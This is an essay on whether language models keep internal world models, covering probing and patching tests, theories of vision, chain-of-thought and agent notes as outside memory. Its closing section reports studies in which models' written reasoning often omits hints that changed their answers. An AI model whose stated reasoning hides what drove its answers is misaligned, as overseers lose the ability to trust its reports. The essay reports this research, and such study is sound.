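The Othello version of the test assigns 0 or 1 at random to every board. After further training on a few examples, a network that organised games by their boards should make the same prediction for games that end in the same position. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one with no such training scored 0.708. The networks trained on Othello were also more likely to make the same prediction for different boards if those boards had the same legal moves, so they seem to have generalised partly from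 the available moves rather than from the discs.

These findings appear to conflict with the editing experiments on Othello-GPT, in which changing the internal board changed the moves, but both results could be true of one network. Editing tests whether the network uses its board to choose moves, while further training tests whether the board is what it uses most readily for another task. Li and colleagues call a world model local if it explains the output only for certain inputs, and they suspect that general-purpose systems may have only local ones.

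### Predictions for Ann's key

The following illustrative experiment gives predictions instead of results. It assumes a model that answers all nine versions of the story correctly. In the original, Ann moves the key to the blue box, Bob swaps blue and green, and the key ends up in the green box. In a second version, called the donor, Ann moves the key to the red box, Bob swaps red and blue, and the key ends up in the blue box.

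The researcher first trains a linear probe on the activation at the last full stop, which comes right after the swap and before any question. In a separate test, she blocks the question's tokens from attending to the first two sentences in every layer, but still lets them attend to the third. In the last test, she replaces the third sentence's cached key and value vectors with the donor's in every layer.

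The donor is useful because each mechanism would produce a different answer. If the model reads a finished location from the third sentence, it will answer "blue". If it reads only which boxes Bob swapped and combines this with Ann's original move to the blue box, it will answer "red". If the third sentence has no effect on its answer, it will still say "green".

| Possibility | Probe right after the swap | Question can't attend to the first two sentences | Third sentence's vectors come from the donor |
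|---|---|---|---|
| Location kept and used | succeeds | still "green" | "blue" |
| Location readable but not used | succeeds | a guess | "red" |
| Location worked out only when asked | no better than on the words | a guess | "red" |

Bob's swap alone leaves all three boxes equally likely, so the guesses are no better than chance. No single test is enough, because the probe cannot show whether the model uses the location, and the other two tests cannot distinguish a location that the model has computed but does not use from one it has not computed.

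Blocking attention is the easiest of the tests to misread, because it cuts the model off from everything stored at the blocked positions as well as from the words. For example, the model might record "key, now in blue" at the second full stop and apply Bob's swap only when asked. Blocking the first two sentences would make it guess, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had been working directly from the words. She could check by blocking only the words before the second full stop and leaving the full stop itself readable. She would learn nothing from blocking all three sentences, because even a model that had stored "green" at the last full stop could no longer reach it.

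The model could also answer correctly despite the block without having already worked out the final location. While processing the third sentence, it might copy the information about Ann's move to that sentence and wait until the question to combine it with the swap. The donor test would again give "blue", because information about both the move and the swap would come from the donor, but the linear probe would fail. A network may also use more than one route at once, and its answers would then be split between those in the table.

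### Whether to start with behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that studies of a model's internal states must be grounded in how it behaves across many contexts. They focus on research into whether language models have beliefs, desires or intentions, and they treat work on world models as part of it. For example, a probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be detecting something other than truth, such as what experts generally believe, if the two coincide for most sentences in the data.

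Even a representation of what is true might not be a belief. A lawyer can accept a client's account for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the circumstances, because belief responds to evidence while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes could detect this difference.

Friedman and Duede draw on a 2017 paper about neuroscience, in which Krakauer and colleagues argued that someone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would be unlikely to discover that flight exists. They likewise think that researchers should first observe how a model's behaviour changes as they vary its training, prompts, tools and earlier conversation, and then use the results to decide what to look for inside it. They recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. They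 would give research on internal mechanisms a secondary role.

A severe test of whether a model can follow the key would use stories in which shortcuts such as naming the last colour fail. It would also vary the task, from answering a question about the green box to using a tool to open the box with the key. Lepori and colleagues' results support this advice, since anyone who measured only the maps in the activations would have overestimated what the models could do with them.

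The main objection to relying on behaviour alone is that systems can behave alike while working differently. Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, and the system must be able to use the information. Using it must enable behaviour that is robust to small changes in circumstances, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. Behavioural tests can establish that the behaviour is robust, but researchers have to examine the system's internal states to find out which one causes it.

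Poor performance doesn't prove that a representation is missing, either. Yetman points out that someone with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they always align it the wrong way round. Some of the networks that failed with grids or forces could likewise have an accurate internal state that they use badly.

Friedman and Duede are most persuasive about practical questions, such as whether to trust a model with a task. A model's behaviour on ordinary stories can't establish when it works out where the key is, because it would give the same answer under all three possibilities. The mechanism may still affect behaviour in untested cases, as it did when Li, Guo and Andreas gave their networks longer sequences than those used in training.

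## How reading a text differs from looking at a scene

The look-up view borrows O'Regan's argument about vision, that people don't need to memorise what they can look at again. That argument was about people with the actual objects in front of them. Applying it to a language model changes two things, because a text replaces the scene and the model's attention replaces the eye. Considering human readers helps separate these changes, since they work from a text like the model but use their eyes like someone viewing a scene.

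### The room keeps itself up to date

Someone who is in the room while Ann and Bob handle the boxes can ignore what they do and still find the key by opening the boxes afterwards. A reader who has paid no attention can go back to the story, but can only reread its description of what happened.

| After | What the boxes contain | What the story so far contains |
|---|---|---|
| the first sentence | the key, in the red box | a statement that the key is in the red box |
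| Ann's move | the key, in the blue box | the same statement, and Ann's move |
| Bob's swap | the key, in the green box | the same statement, Ann's move and Bob's swap |

In the room, the swap itself puts the key in the green box, and the observer can learn the result by looking. Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model depends on this, because doing without a model makes sense only if the world does the updating. A story lists the events, and the reader must do the updating. Similarly, a spectator at a chessboard can see where the pieces are, while someone who has only the list of moves must play them through. Rereading a text reveals the present situation only if the writer has stated it.

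However, a text is a better source than a scene for what happened earlier. The boxes contain no trace of where the key used to be, and people in the change-blindness experiments missed changes partly because they could no longer see the earlier picture. A reader can compare the key's first and second locations at any time, since both are on the page.

O'Regan and Noë distinguish seeing a thing from knowing how to bring it into view. A person may know that she could see what is behind her by turning round, or what is in a box by lifting the lid, but she does not yet see those things. Blinking or moving her eyes does not change how they appear to her, as it would if they were in sight. Someone in the room with the key in its closed box therefore does not see it either, but she can lift the lid, whereas a reader cannot bring the key into view by moving her eyes. The page can serve as an outside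 memory for sentences about the key, but the theory claims more than that for a visible scene.

### Nothing marks a sentence as out of date

Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014), use two terms from Myin's earlier work with O'Regan and Noë to explain how seeing a thing differs from imagining it. "Bodiliness" means that the input changes systematically when the perceiver moves. "Grabbiness" means that certain changes in the surroundings, such as a flash or a sudden loud noise, seize the perceiver's attention.

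A transformer's context has very little grabbiness. The network processes each new token as it arrives, but the earlier ones don't change. "The key is in the red box" remains in the context with the same vectors after the key has moved twice. A network can learn to prefer the latest statement about a thing, which is enough when Ann names the key's new box. Bob's swap is harder because his sentence doesn't mention the key or show that the statement about Ann's move is now out of date. The network has to work out that connection.

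Looking at a room again corrects an outdated memory of it, so the earlier comparison counted the risk of being out of date only against storing. But rereading the first sentence of the story gives the same outdated location that the reader would have remembered. If she checks nothing else, the risk is the same whether she rereads or remembers, so it is no longer a reason not to store the location, and only the effort of looking and storing matters. She could avoid the error by rereading everything that came later, but then each look would take as much work as following the story.

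The context has hardly any bodiliness either. Moving the eye changes its input by revealing more of a scene that was already there. A language model can change its own input only by writing, which adds new text. If the model continues the story with "Carol opens the green box and finds", the next words come from the model too. They may be right, but they are a further inference from the text, so they cannot correct a mistaken inference the way looking into the box would. Writing resembles looking only when something outside the model responds, such as a user or a program that opens a file.

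### Cheap looks, but not many in a row

The eye sees fine detail in only one place at a time, whereas a language model's attention covers every earlier position in every layer. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), a philosophical study of language models, reports that GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 attention heads each. At the last of the story's 27 tokens, a network of that size makes 248,832 comparisons between queries and key vectors (27 × 96 × 96) before it predicts the next token.

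The difference is smaller than that number suggests, because a head compares all the positions but cannot take in much from every one. Its output is a weighted average, so the more positions it draws on, the less each contributes. To retrieve one colour from a long story, a head must put most of its weight on one or a few positions. Attention is therefore selective, as gaze is, although it selects after comparing everything, whereas a person chooses where to look with only a blurred view of the rest of the scene.

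Human readers have an advantage over transformers when each look-up depends on the one before. Tracing a box back through a hundred random swaps takes about 67 such look-ups, and a person with the page in front of her can run a finger up the lines, taking as many steps as she needs before answering. A transformer can easily do many look-ups in parallel, but only a limited number in sequence. It has to fit the dependent look-ups into its layers before it writes the next token, unless it has learned to combine the swaps in groups. The case for outside memory in vision assumes that the viewer can always look again, which a transformer can't always do in the middle of a prediction.

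### Whether the cache is outside

A viewer's earlier glances at a scene don't change the light that later reaches the eye. At the end of the story, however, the network's attention retrieves cached vectors for the earlier text, and in every layer after the first, these vectors contain any interpretation the network had already formed.

A transformer cannot reread with hindsight quite as a person can. Someone who finishes a detective story and turns back to the first page reads it differently, but a transformer's vectors for that page do not change as it processes the rest of the story. If a user pasted the first page in again at the end, the vectors for the second copy could incorporate information from the whole story.

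Once the network has cached its vectors for the earlier words, it no longer uses the words themselves. If someone deleted the text of the first two sentences but kept their cached vectors, the model would give the same probabilities for the next token. So when a model "consults its context", it uses vectors that it computed earlier. Whether this counts as consulting something external depends on whether the cache counts as part of the model.

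In the blog post *Memory as an inside world*, Brette accepts that an observer with a fast-moving eye would gain nothing by storing a detailed picture of the scene. But people also remember what is behind them and what faces look like. He tentatively suggests taking the phrase "looking at something in memory" literally. We usually draw the boundary between mind and world at the senses, but we could draw it further in, so that the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, falls outside. The mind would then query the hippocampus and observe what comes back, much as it moves the eyes and observes what they deliver.

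The boundary of a transformer can likewise be drawn in different places. A boundary drawn where the text enters puts the cache inside. A boundary drawn around only the computation for the current token puts the cache outside. That computation sends queries to the cache and gets back values, but it cannot change anything at earlier positions. Brette also lists ways in which memory still differs from the world, and in most of these the cache resembles memory. Nothing unpredictable happens in it, and one cannot interact with it as one can with physical things. Unlike human memory, it keeps the stored vectors exactly or almost exactly, rather than in less detail.

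Either boundary is defensible, so the choice between them cannot settle whether a language model has a world model. A better test is whether the network has to make the record it uses. O'Regan's proposal is attractive because a viewer who can look at the scene does not need to make a copy of it. The location of a record is a poor guide to whether the organism had to make it, as another of Brette's examples shows. A slime mould, which has no brain, leaves a trace on the ground where it has been and avoids going back over it. The trace is outside the organism, but the organism had to make it. If the cached vectors at the second full stop contain "key, now in blue", the network has computed that fact and stored it, wherever we draw the boundary. Such a record supports the internal-model view, and calling the cache an outside memory does not show that the network could do without one.

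### What an enactive theory makes of language models

The status of the cache also affects a claim by Barandiaran and Almendros that a transformer has no internal state and no memory. They write from the enactive tradition, which explains minds through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings. In their account, no step of the model's processing stores any information, so only the text it has produced remains from one step to the next. This text returns as input in what they call "externalized" feedback. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs he leaves for himself.

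This is right as a claim about information, since the text and the weights determine everything in the cache, but it is misleading as a description of the running system. The film's hero has to reread each note and work out again what it means, whereas a transformer with a cache keeps the results of its earlier reading. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge in a footnote that the system avoids reprocessing the whole input for every new token, and it can do so only because it has stored those results.

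Barandiaran and Almendros's main conclusion concerns agency, and most of it still holds after this correction. They argue that an agent must produce and maintain itself as a distinct individual, have norms of its own that arise from what keeps it going, and be the source of its interactions with the environment. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes the membrane that separates it from the water, sugar is good for it because it would otherwise fall apart, and it regulates its own movement. A language model depends on people for its existence, gets its goals from training and waits for a prompt. Only the last of these failings involves memory, and they accept that a model that takes its own output as input can partly escape being merely reactive.

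A perfect record of the three boxes would not make a model an agent by these standards, and its lack of agency is not evidence that it lacks such a record. But this account of agency does affect the analogy with vision. For O'Regan and Noë, perceivers see by exploring, with a practised grasp of how the input will change as they explore. Barandiaran and Almendros describe language models as automata for conversation, whose output has the structure of purposeful talk because human purposes shaped the training text. If that is right, a transformer retrieves without exploring, so the sensorimotor theory of seeing does not apply to it, though an engineer can still use the idea of outside memory.

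### Tasks about things that are not there

An older argument appears to favour internal models for anything that works with text. In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied to Brooks and others who had built or modelled systems without representations. They granted that such systems worked, but pointed out that the surroundings always supplied a suitable signal. Other tasks, which they called representation-hungry, involve things that are absent, or things so varied in appearance that no single signal marks them. They describe macaques that avoid fighting any monkey they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, since she is likely to come to its aid. The avoidance lasts long after the grooming has stopped, so the macaque seems to need some internal representation of it.

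Keeping track of Ann's key appears to be representation-hungry on both counts. The key is not in front of the reader, and it may never have existed. A text can also convey that the key is in the blue box in many ways, such as "Ann moves it to the blue box", "she put it in the blue one" or "the blue box is no longer empty", which have little in common as strings of tokens.

Degenaar and Myin reply that an object's absence does not by itself create a need for representations. Someone who walks round a sideboard in her hallway every day might take the same curved path in the dark after somebody has removed it. If she needed no representation of the sideboard while it was there, she needs none now, because she is doing just what she did before. They argue similarly that if imagining a thing partly re-enacts seeing it, imagery needs representations only if seeing does. As evidence of this re-enactment,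 they cite findings that people who imagine an object make some of the eye movements they would make in looking at it, and that making random eye movements disrupts the image.

In reply to the point about varied appearances, they argue that many causes can have the same effect without the effect representing any of them. For example, a hand, a puff of air or a magnet can each move a small piece of iron, but the movement doesn't represent whichever one caused it.

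The sideboard argument applies well to text. A language model that reads about Ann's key performs the same computation whether the story is true or invented, so the absence of the key cannot determine that computation. The argument about imagery is less helpful, because a model trained only on text has never seen a key and so has no act of seeing to re-enact. Degenaar and Myin also suggest, without developing the idea, that sophisticated thought might involve only public symbols, and language is the obvious example. But they think a person could exercise skills with such symbols after the symbols were gone, whereas a transformer still has the words, or vectors computed from them, in its context.

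Facchin's later paper, *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, attacks the argument from another side. He thinks that Degenaar and Myin misread it as a claim that representations are necessary, and that Clark and Toribio only challenged their opponents to explain such tasks without them. He argues that the challenge tacitly assumes that when a thing supplies no usable information about itself, its surroundings generally supply none either. His counterexample is Benedetta, who lands at an airport 60 kilometres from Milan and wants to see the cathedral. She has never been to the city and has no mental map of it, but she finds the cathedral with the help of station signs, metro maps, her phone and passers-by. Other examples are expert bartenders, who line up glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make, and some wasps, which mark the places they have searched with a chemical.

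Facchin's point applies almost perfectly to text. A key described in a text sends no signal to the reader, but the page contains plenty of information about it. The key's absence therefore gives no reason to expect a network to keep its own copy of what the sentences state.

Facchin answers an objector who points out that the signs still need interpreting. Someone who has not learned to read an exit sign cannot work out from its shape where the exit is. Facchin replies that he is removing an argument for representations and does not have to explain how Benedetta reads signs. He does not claim that her head contains no representations. His reply is a fair answer to a philosopher who relies on that argument, but it does not explain how a language model gets from the words to the situation, which is what interpreters of these models most want to know.

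Facchin gives the example of a simple neural network that learned to tell mines from rocks by the sound that bounced off them, although the echoes have no obvious distinguishing mark. The network had no layer between input and output and so, he argues, nowhere to keep a representation. Such a network could not follow the key in all nine stories about Ann's move and Bob's swap, because it can only add up separate contributions from the words. A network that gets all nine right must have some intermediate state that combines the move with the swap. This gives us reason to expect internal states of some kind because of the computation the story requires, not because the key is absent. It does not settle when the network combines the two events, or whether the result is a record of the whole situation.

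Facchin also argues that, even if surroundings usually provided too little information, representationalists would have to admit that their opponents had already met the challenge. A small ball nearby and one twice as large at twice the distance can produce the same round image on the retina, so by the representationalists' own account even ordinary vision deals with things that no single signal marks. Robots like Brooks's cope with such things, and Clark and Toribio grant that they do so without representations. If varied appearance is enough to make a task representation-hungry, the label is also of little help with texts, because it would apply even to recognising that "key" and "KEY" are the same word, and so would not distinguish following the situation a text describes from reading the text's first word.

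Some information is in neither the scene nor the text. Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, argues that planning over time is very hard to explain without representations, even if thinking about absent and abstract things is not. A traveller may be able to work out from her surroundings how to reach the cathedral, but normally not that she has decided to go there. Similarly, if a model has not written down an intention, such as the number it is supposed to have chosen in a guessing game, the intention does not follow from the text, unlike the key's location. If the model has the intention, it must be in the activations, and the outside-memory argument gives no reason to think that the model can manage without it.

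### People who can look back

Human readers face the same choice between keeping information in mind and rereading the text. Psychologists call a reader's mental record of what a text describes a situation model, and they disagree about how detailed it is. Minimalists hold that readers without a special purpose infer only what connects neighbouring sentences or comes readily to mind. Constructionists hold that these readers also work out why things happen and what the characters are trying to do. A minimalist could expect a casual reader of Ann's story to notice Bob's swap without working out what it means for the key.

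People use the page as an outside memory. Between 10 and 15 per cent of eye movements in reading go backwards. Readers make fewer of them when an experimenter hides the words already read, which suggests that they look back in order to reread. In *Don't Believe What You Read (Only Once)* (2014), Elizabeth Schotter, Randy Tran and Keith Rayner tested whether this rereading matters. They were responding to speed-reading apps that flash one word at a time so that the eyes need not move. People read either normally or from a display that masked each word as soon as their eyes had passed it, so that they could look back but not reread.

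Readers understood less when a mask kept them from rereading. According to UC San Diego's account of the study, this was true of both straightforward and ambiguous sentences, so people also go back when a sentence has not misled them. The mask put readers roughly in the position of a recurrent network, which receives each word once and has to rely on what it has stored.

This is good evidence that people don't store everything they will need from a sentence, but it is not evidence against their storing a model of the situation. A reader may go back because a new word doesn't fit her model. Rereading can then help her correct her first interpretation, whereas a transformer cannot revise what it computed at the original words. The experiment also used single sentences, and keeping track of a sentence is different from keeping track of a key over several pages.

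How people read also depends on what they have to do with the text. *Comprehension demands modulate re-reading, but not first-pass reading behavior* (Weiss, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2018) reports that changing how well people had to understand a text changed how they reread it, but not how they read it the first time. We would expect this if people took in about the same amount on the first pass and went back for whatever else the task required. But eye movements show only where people looked, so two readers could move their eyes through Ann's story in the same way even if only one kept track of the key.

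### Which parts of the analogy hold

Reading a text is most like looking at a scene when the text resembles a phone book. Each entry states its fact explicitly and doesn't change the meaning of any other, so a reader who can find the right line doesn't need to learn the rest. A transformer can use attention to look up an entry much as a person uses their eyes to check a detail in a scene, but more efficiently. Both have learned how to find the information, so neither needs an internal copy of it.

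Working out the current state of things from a text, rather than seeing it in a scene, is hardest when the text is a list of Othello moves. The list doesn't show the current board, each move may change the results of earlier ones, and rereading gives only the same moves. Someone looking at a real board can see where the discs are now. A transformer has to compute the board state from the moves within a limited number of layers, and attention can spare it this computation only by retrieving a result already computed at an earlier token position.

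Ann's story lies between the two. A model does not need to copy the statement that the key began in the red box, because that statement stays in the text. The key's current location in the green box is not stated, so the model must work it out. The theory of vision gives no reason to expect the model to wait for the question before working it out.

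## Reasoning text, notes and files as memory outside the network

The text in a transformer's context is an outside memory only in a loose sense, because attention reads vectors that the network has already computed from it. The description fits better when a system writes something down and reads it again. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering takes in its own words as new input. An agent (a language model that uses tools in a loop) can save a document to disk and open it only when needed.

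### A result that the first layer can read

A model can get around the depth limit on chains of updates by writing. According to Mozer and colleagues, it converts a deep representation into output tokens, which then become input. The next update can therefore start in the first layer and use the network's full depth.

Take Bob's three swaps of the key, coin and ring again. After each one, the model writes down the contents of the red, blue and green boxes, in that order:

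| Line | Latest record | Next swap in the story | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | key, coin, ring | red and blue | coin, key, ring |
| 2 | coin, key, ring | blue and green | coin, ring, key |
| 3 | coin, ring, key | red and blue | ring, coin, key |

Each line requires one simple update, which applies the next swap to the latest record. A hundred swaps would take a hundred lines, but the last line would need no more layers than the first.

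Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer can track any process with a fixed, finite number of states if it reads the whole input and then writes one state for each input token before answering. Such written steps are usually called a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows the same for sequences of rearrangements of five objects, which a transformer of fixed depth probably cannot track at every length without writing intermediate steps.

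The difficult part of the proof is finding the right swap. The latest state is easy to get, because it is the token the network has just written. But on line 2 the network needs the second swap, so it has to keep count. Suppose that each swap and each record is a single token. A head that spreads its attention evenly over *k* tokens, of which one has the value 1 and the others 0, outputs 1/*k*. The network can use this to compute 1/*k* on line *k* and 1/*j* at swap *j*. It then turns each such number *a* into a vector:

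φ(*a*) = (*a*, 1, −*a*, −1) / √(2(*a*² + 1))

The dot product of two of these vectors is 1 only if the two numbers are equal. On line 2, the first swap scores 0.95, the second 1 and the third 0.99. These scores are very close, but the proof assumes an idealised head that puts all its weight on the highest score.

The benefit of written reasoning depends on how much the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that written steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can follow any finite-state process. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time.

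They also proved a limit on memory. Because a computer imitating the model can recompute the activations from the text, it has to store only the *t*(*n*) tokens written so far and a small working space, apart from the input itself:

CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*)

Here CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the set of problems a transformer can solve with *t*(*n*) written steps on an input of length *n*, and SPACE is the set a computer can solve with that much memory, up to a constant factor. In this sense, the written text is the system's memory. The theorems show what a transformer could do with suitable weights but, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, they do not show that training will find those weights.

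Mozer and colleagues call written thinking a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically, such as which kind of bank a man with a fishing rod is visiting. Writing also requires a full pass through the network for every token. But people talk themselves through some tasks. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* compares language models with inner speech and draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that talking to themselves helps children solve problems. A child learning to tie shoelaces may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to keep the steps in order. Following Bob's swaps is more like tying shoelaces than like working out which kind of bank is meant, so writing seems a reasonable way to do it.

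### Keeping the text out of the network

Written reasoning still shares the context with everything else the model has been given. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) instead store the prompt outside the context, as a variable in a programming environment. They give the model little more than the prompt's length and its opening. The model writes code to search the text, split it or print short passages. The code can also pass a piece of the text to another language model and store the reply in a new variable. Only a shortened version of whatever the code prints enters the model's context. The system returns an answer once the code stores one in a reserved variable.

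This is much closer to O'Regan's idea than attention is. An ordinary transformer processes every word of the prompt before it answers. Here, most of the text may never reach the main model, and each look at it is an action the model has to choose.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested the method on four kinds of task. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about collections of program files. BrowseComp-Plus consists of questions that require combining information from several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model must classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results, and in OOLONG-Pairs it must consider nearly every pair of entries. The scores are for GPT-5, with a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, handling the extra calls. They are percentages, except in the last column, which combines precision and completeness in a score from 0 to 100.

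| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt in the context | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt as a variable, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Prompt as a variable, with calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The benefit over ordinary reading is overstated in the first two columns, because many of those prompts did not fit into GPT-5's context of 272,000 tokens. The BrowseComp-Plus prompts had 6 to 11 million tokens. The prompts did fit for OOLONG, at 131,000 tokens, and OOLONG-Pairs, at 32,000.

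On OOLONG, systems that could access the text only through code scored lower than those that read the whole list. Code can search for keywords, but it cannot judge what an entry is about without calling other models. The best results on the two OOLONG tasks came from systems that could have a model interpret each piece, store the interpretations and compute with them. The original text stays outside the network, but the system still has to build a second record of interpretations that the text does not contain.

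Looking up text stored outside the context can also be slow. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the study with two other models, using 20 questions per condition and a single run. On a simple search for one hidden item, both models scored 100 per cent with the text in their context. With the text in a variable, DeepSeek v3.2 fell to 85 per cent and Kimi K2 to 90, and DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. On OOLONG, Kimi fell from 86.6 to 60. DeepSeek rose from 0 to 42.1, but its zero was largely due to format, because it had wrapped the answers it found in long explanations. The samples are small, but the results fit the earlier calculation about when to look again. If the text fits in the context and the model handles it well there, reading it through attention is far more efficient.

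### Files that change

The files an agent works with often change. If a program has rewritten a file since the agent last opened it, the agent can see the current contents by opening it again, while an earlier description of the file may be out of date.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) describes agents that hold file paths, web links and stored queries in their context and load the contents "just in time". Claude Code, the company's programming agent, searches files directly rather than relying on an index that may be out of date. File names, folders, sizes and dates help the agent decide where to search.

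Even these agents store a lot. Claude Code loads a file of standing instructions at the start. When its context is nearly full, it replaces the conversation with a summary and keeps the five files it used most recently. Anthropic warns that a summary can drop a detail that only later turns out to matter. A recurrent network can lose details in the same way each time it processes a token.

Agents also keep notes. One version of Claude playing a Pokémon game kept count of its training over thousands of steps and drew maps of the regions it had explored, without instructions on how to organise its notes. After its context was cleared, it read the notes and carried on. It could not have recovered the maps or the count from the game's screen, which shows only the player's surroundings. But Anthropic gives no figures for the same agent without notes.

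### Agents with and without notes

In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer questions about books of up to 2.5 million tokens with no more than 20,000 tokens in its context at a time. The model searches the book, reads passages and writes notes on what it has found. When its context fills up, it keeps the notes and its latest work and discards the rest. It answered 58.6 per cent of questions correctly when it had to stop at the end of one context, and 66.9 per cent when it could continue with its notes. Some of that gain must come from the additional reading, so the difference does not measure the effect of the notes alone.

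Models that can keep useful notes do not necessarily do so. GPT-5.5 never wrote a note, although its instructions described the tool. It scored 13.1 per cent, mostly because its answers were in the wrong format; with the format corrected, it would have scored 57.1 per cent. The small model had to learn the habit from examples. When the researchers trained it only by rewarding good results, it almost stopped opening new contexts within 20 training steps. GLM-5.3, which is about a hundred times larger and could handle the whole book in its context, was still more accurate that way (74.3 per cent) than as a searching agent (69.3 per cent).

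A second experiment bears more directly on the dispute between look-up and internal models because it compares a full history with a written account of the present. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave some agents a complete record of their actions and observations. Other agents kept a list of the relevant things, their current states and relationships, and what the agents still had to find out or do. A separate check looked for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed. The table gives percentage success rates on household tasks (ALFWorld) and on tasks with long descriptions of the environment (LOCA-Bench).

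| Task and model | Full history | Written state with check | Written state without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.7-Plus | 62.7 | 88.8 | 73.9 |
| ALFWorld, Kimi-K3 | 81.3 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-5.3 | 93.3 | 97.0 | 94.8 |
| LOCA-Bench, Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6 | 56.4 | 44.6 |
| LOCA-Bench, Kimi-K3 | 69.7 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| LOCA-Bench, GLM-5.3 | 62.9 | 70.9 | 62.7 |

A history contains everything needed to work out the present state, yet agents did better when they also kept that state up to date in writing. The system also detected when an agent was not making progress and redirected it, so the written state was not the only difference. Even with that help, a written state that was not checked was hardly better than the history on LOCA-Bench, and slightly worse for two of the three models. Checking also takes many more tokens. The full method used about five times as many as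 the plain history on a benchmark about diagnosing faults in computer systems.

An unreliable record can be worse for an agent than no record. In *AdaMEM* (2026), an agent that wrote its own strategies with no successful past attempts to draw on scored 34.8 per cent on ALFWorld, compared with 45.2 per cent for an agent with no memory. Its strategies were often based on misunderstandings of what had happened. *InfiAgent* (2026) describes the same danger for agents that keep their working state in files, where a wrong conclusion can carry over into later steps.

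### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers ask whether a written record can be part of a person's memory, and a version of that question applies to an AI system's notes. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas Inga, who doesn't have the disease, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. They don't extend this to every written record. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without further thought. They also consider requiring that he accepted the information at some point in the past.

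By these standards, the map in the Pokémon notes is a good candidate for memory, since the agent made it, reads it after every reset and acts on it. A book that an agent searches is more like a library, because the agent has not yet taken in most of its contents. Written reasoning is always available to a model, but the model doesn't always act on it. Gemini 3, for example, wrote down 42 and then rejected a guess of 42. Otto's notebook would likewise be a poor memory if he didn't act on the address he read in it.

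The conditions are useful even to someone who rejects the conclusion about belief, because they separate records that guide a system from records that are merely nearby. They also affect what counts as a world model. Suppose an agent's file contains the line "key: green box", and the agent has not yet opened the file in its current context. The activations may hold nothing about the key, in which case a probe would not find its location. But if the system includes the file, anyone can read the location there. Whether the agent has a model of the boxes then depends, as with the key-value cache, on where one draws the agent's boundary.

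### What the writing leaves out

Written records are most useful for interpreting an agent when it starts afresh with only its notes. Its old cached vectors are gone, so any information it still has about its earlier work must be in the notes or in something else it can consult, such as a file it changed. For example, if none of these sources records where a key is, the agent no longer has that information.

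A single context has no such bottleneck. When the model writes "coin, ring, key", later positions can draw on those words, but also on the original story and everything the network computed while processing it. The model may use the written line as its record, or the line may merely accompany a computation that doesn't depend on it.

Editing the swap table is one way to test whether the model relies on it. A researcher could change line 2 from "coin, ring, key" to "key, ring, coin" and let the model continue. After Bob's last swap, the key will be in the blue box if the model works from the written line, or in the green box if it works from the story. An answer of "green" would still be ambiguous, because the model might have read the altered line and corrected the mistake.

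Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic made such changes in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The model relied heavily on its written reasoning in some tasks but mostly gave the same answer regardless in others. One would expect this variation if models need written steps only for problems that are too long for a single pass. Lepori and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did better with its written reasoning turned off, which also suggests that the useful computation does not always happen in the written text.

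Reasoning can also omit something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each mentioned it less than half the time. Both models are now old, and the rates may be different for their successors. Some recent models also write reasoning that is harder for people to read.

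A model can also answer from its weights instead of from an outside record. In one of Wang's tests, DeepSeek had to find a "magic number" hidden in a stored text that it could look up. It answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable.
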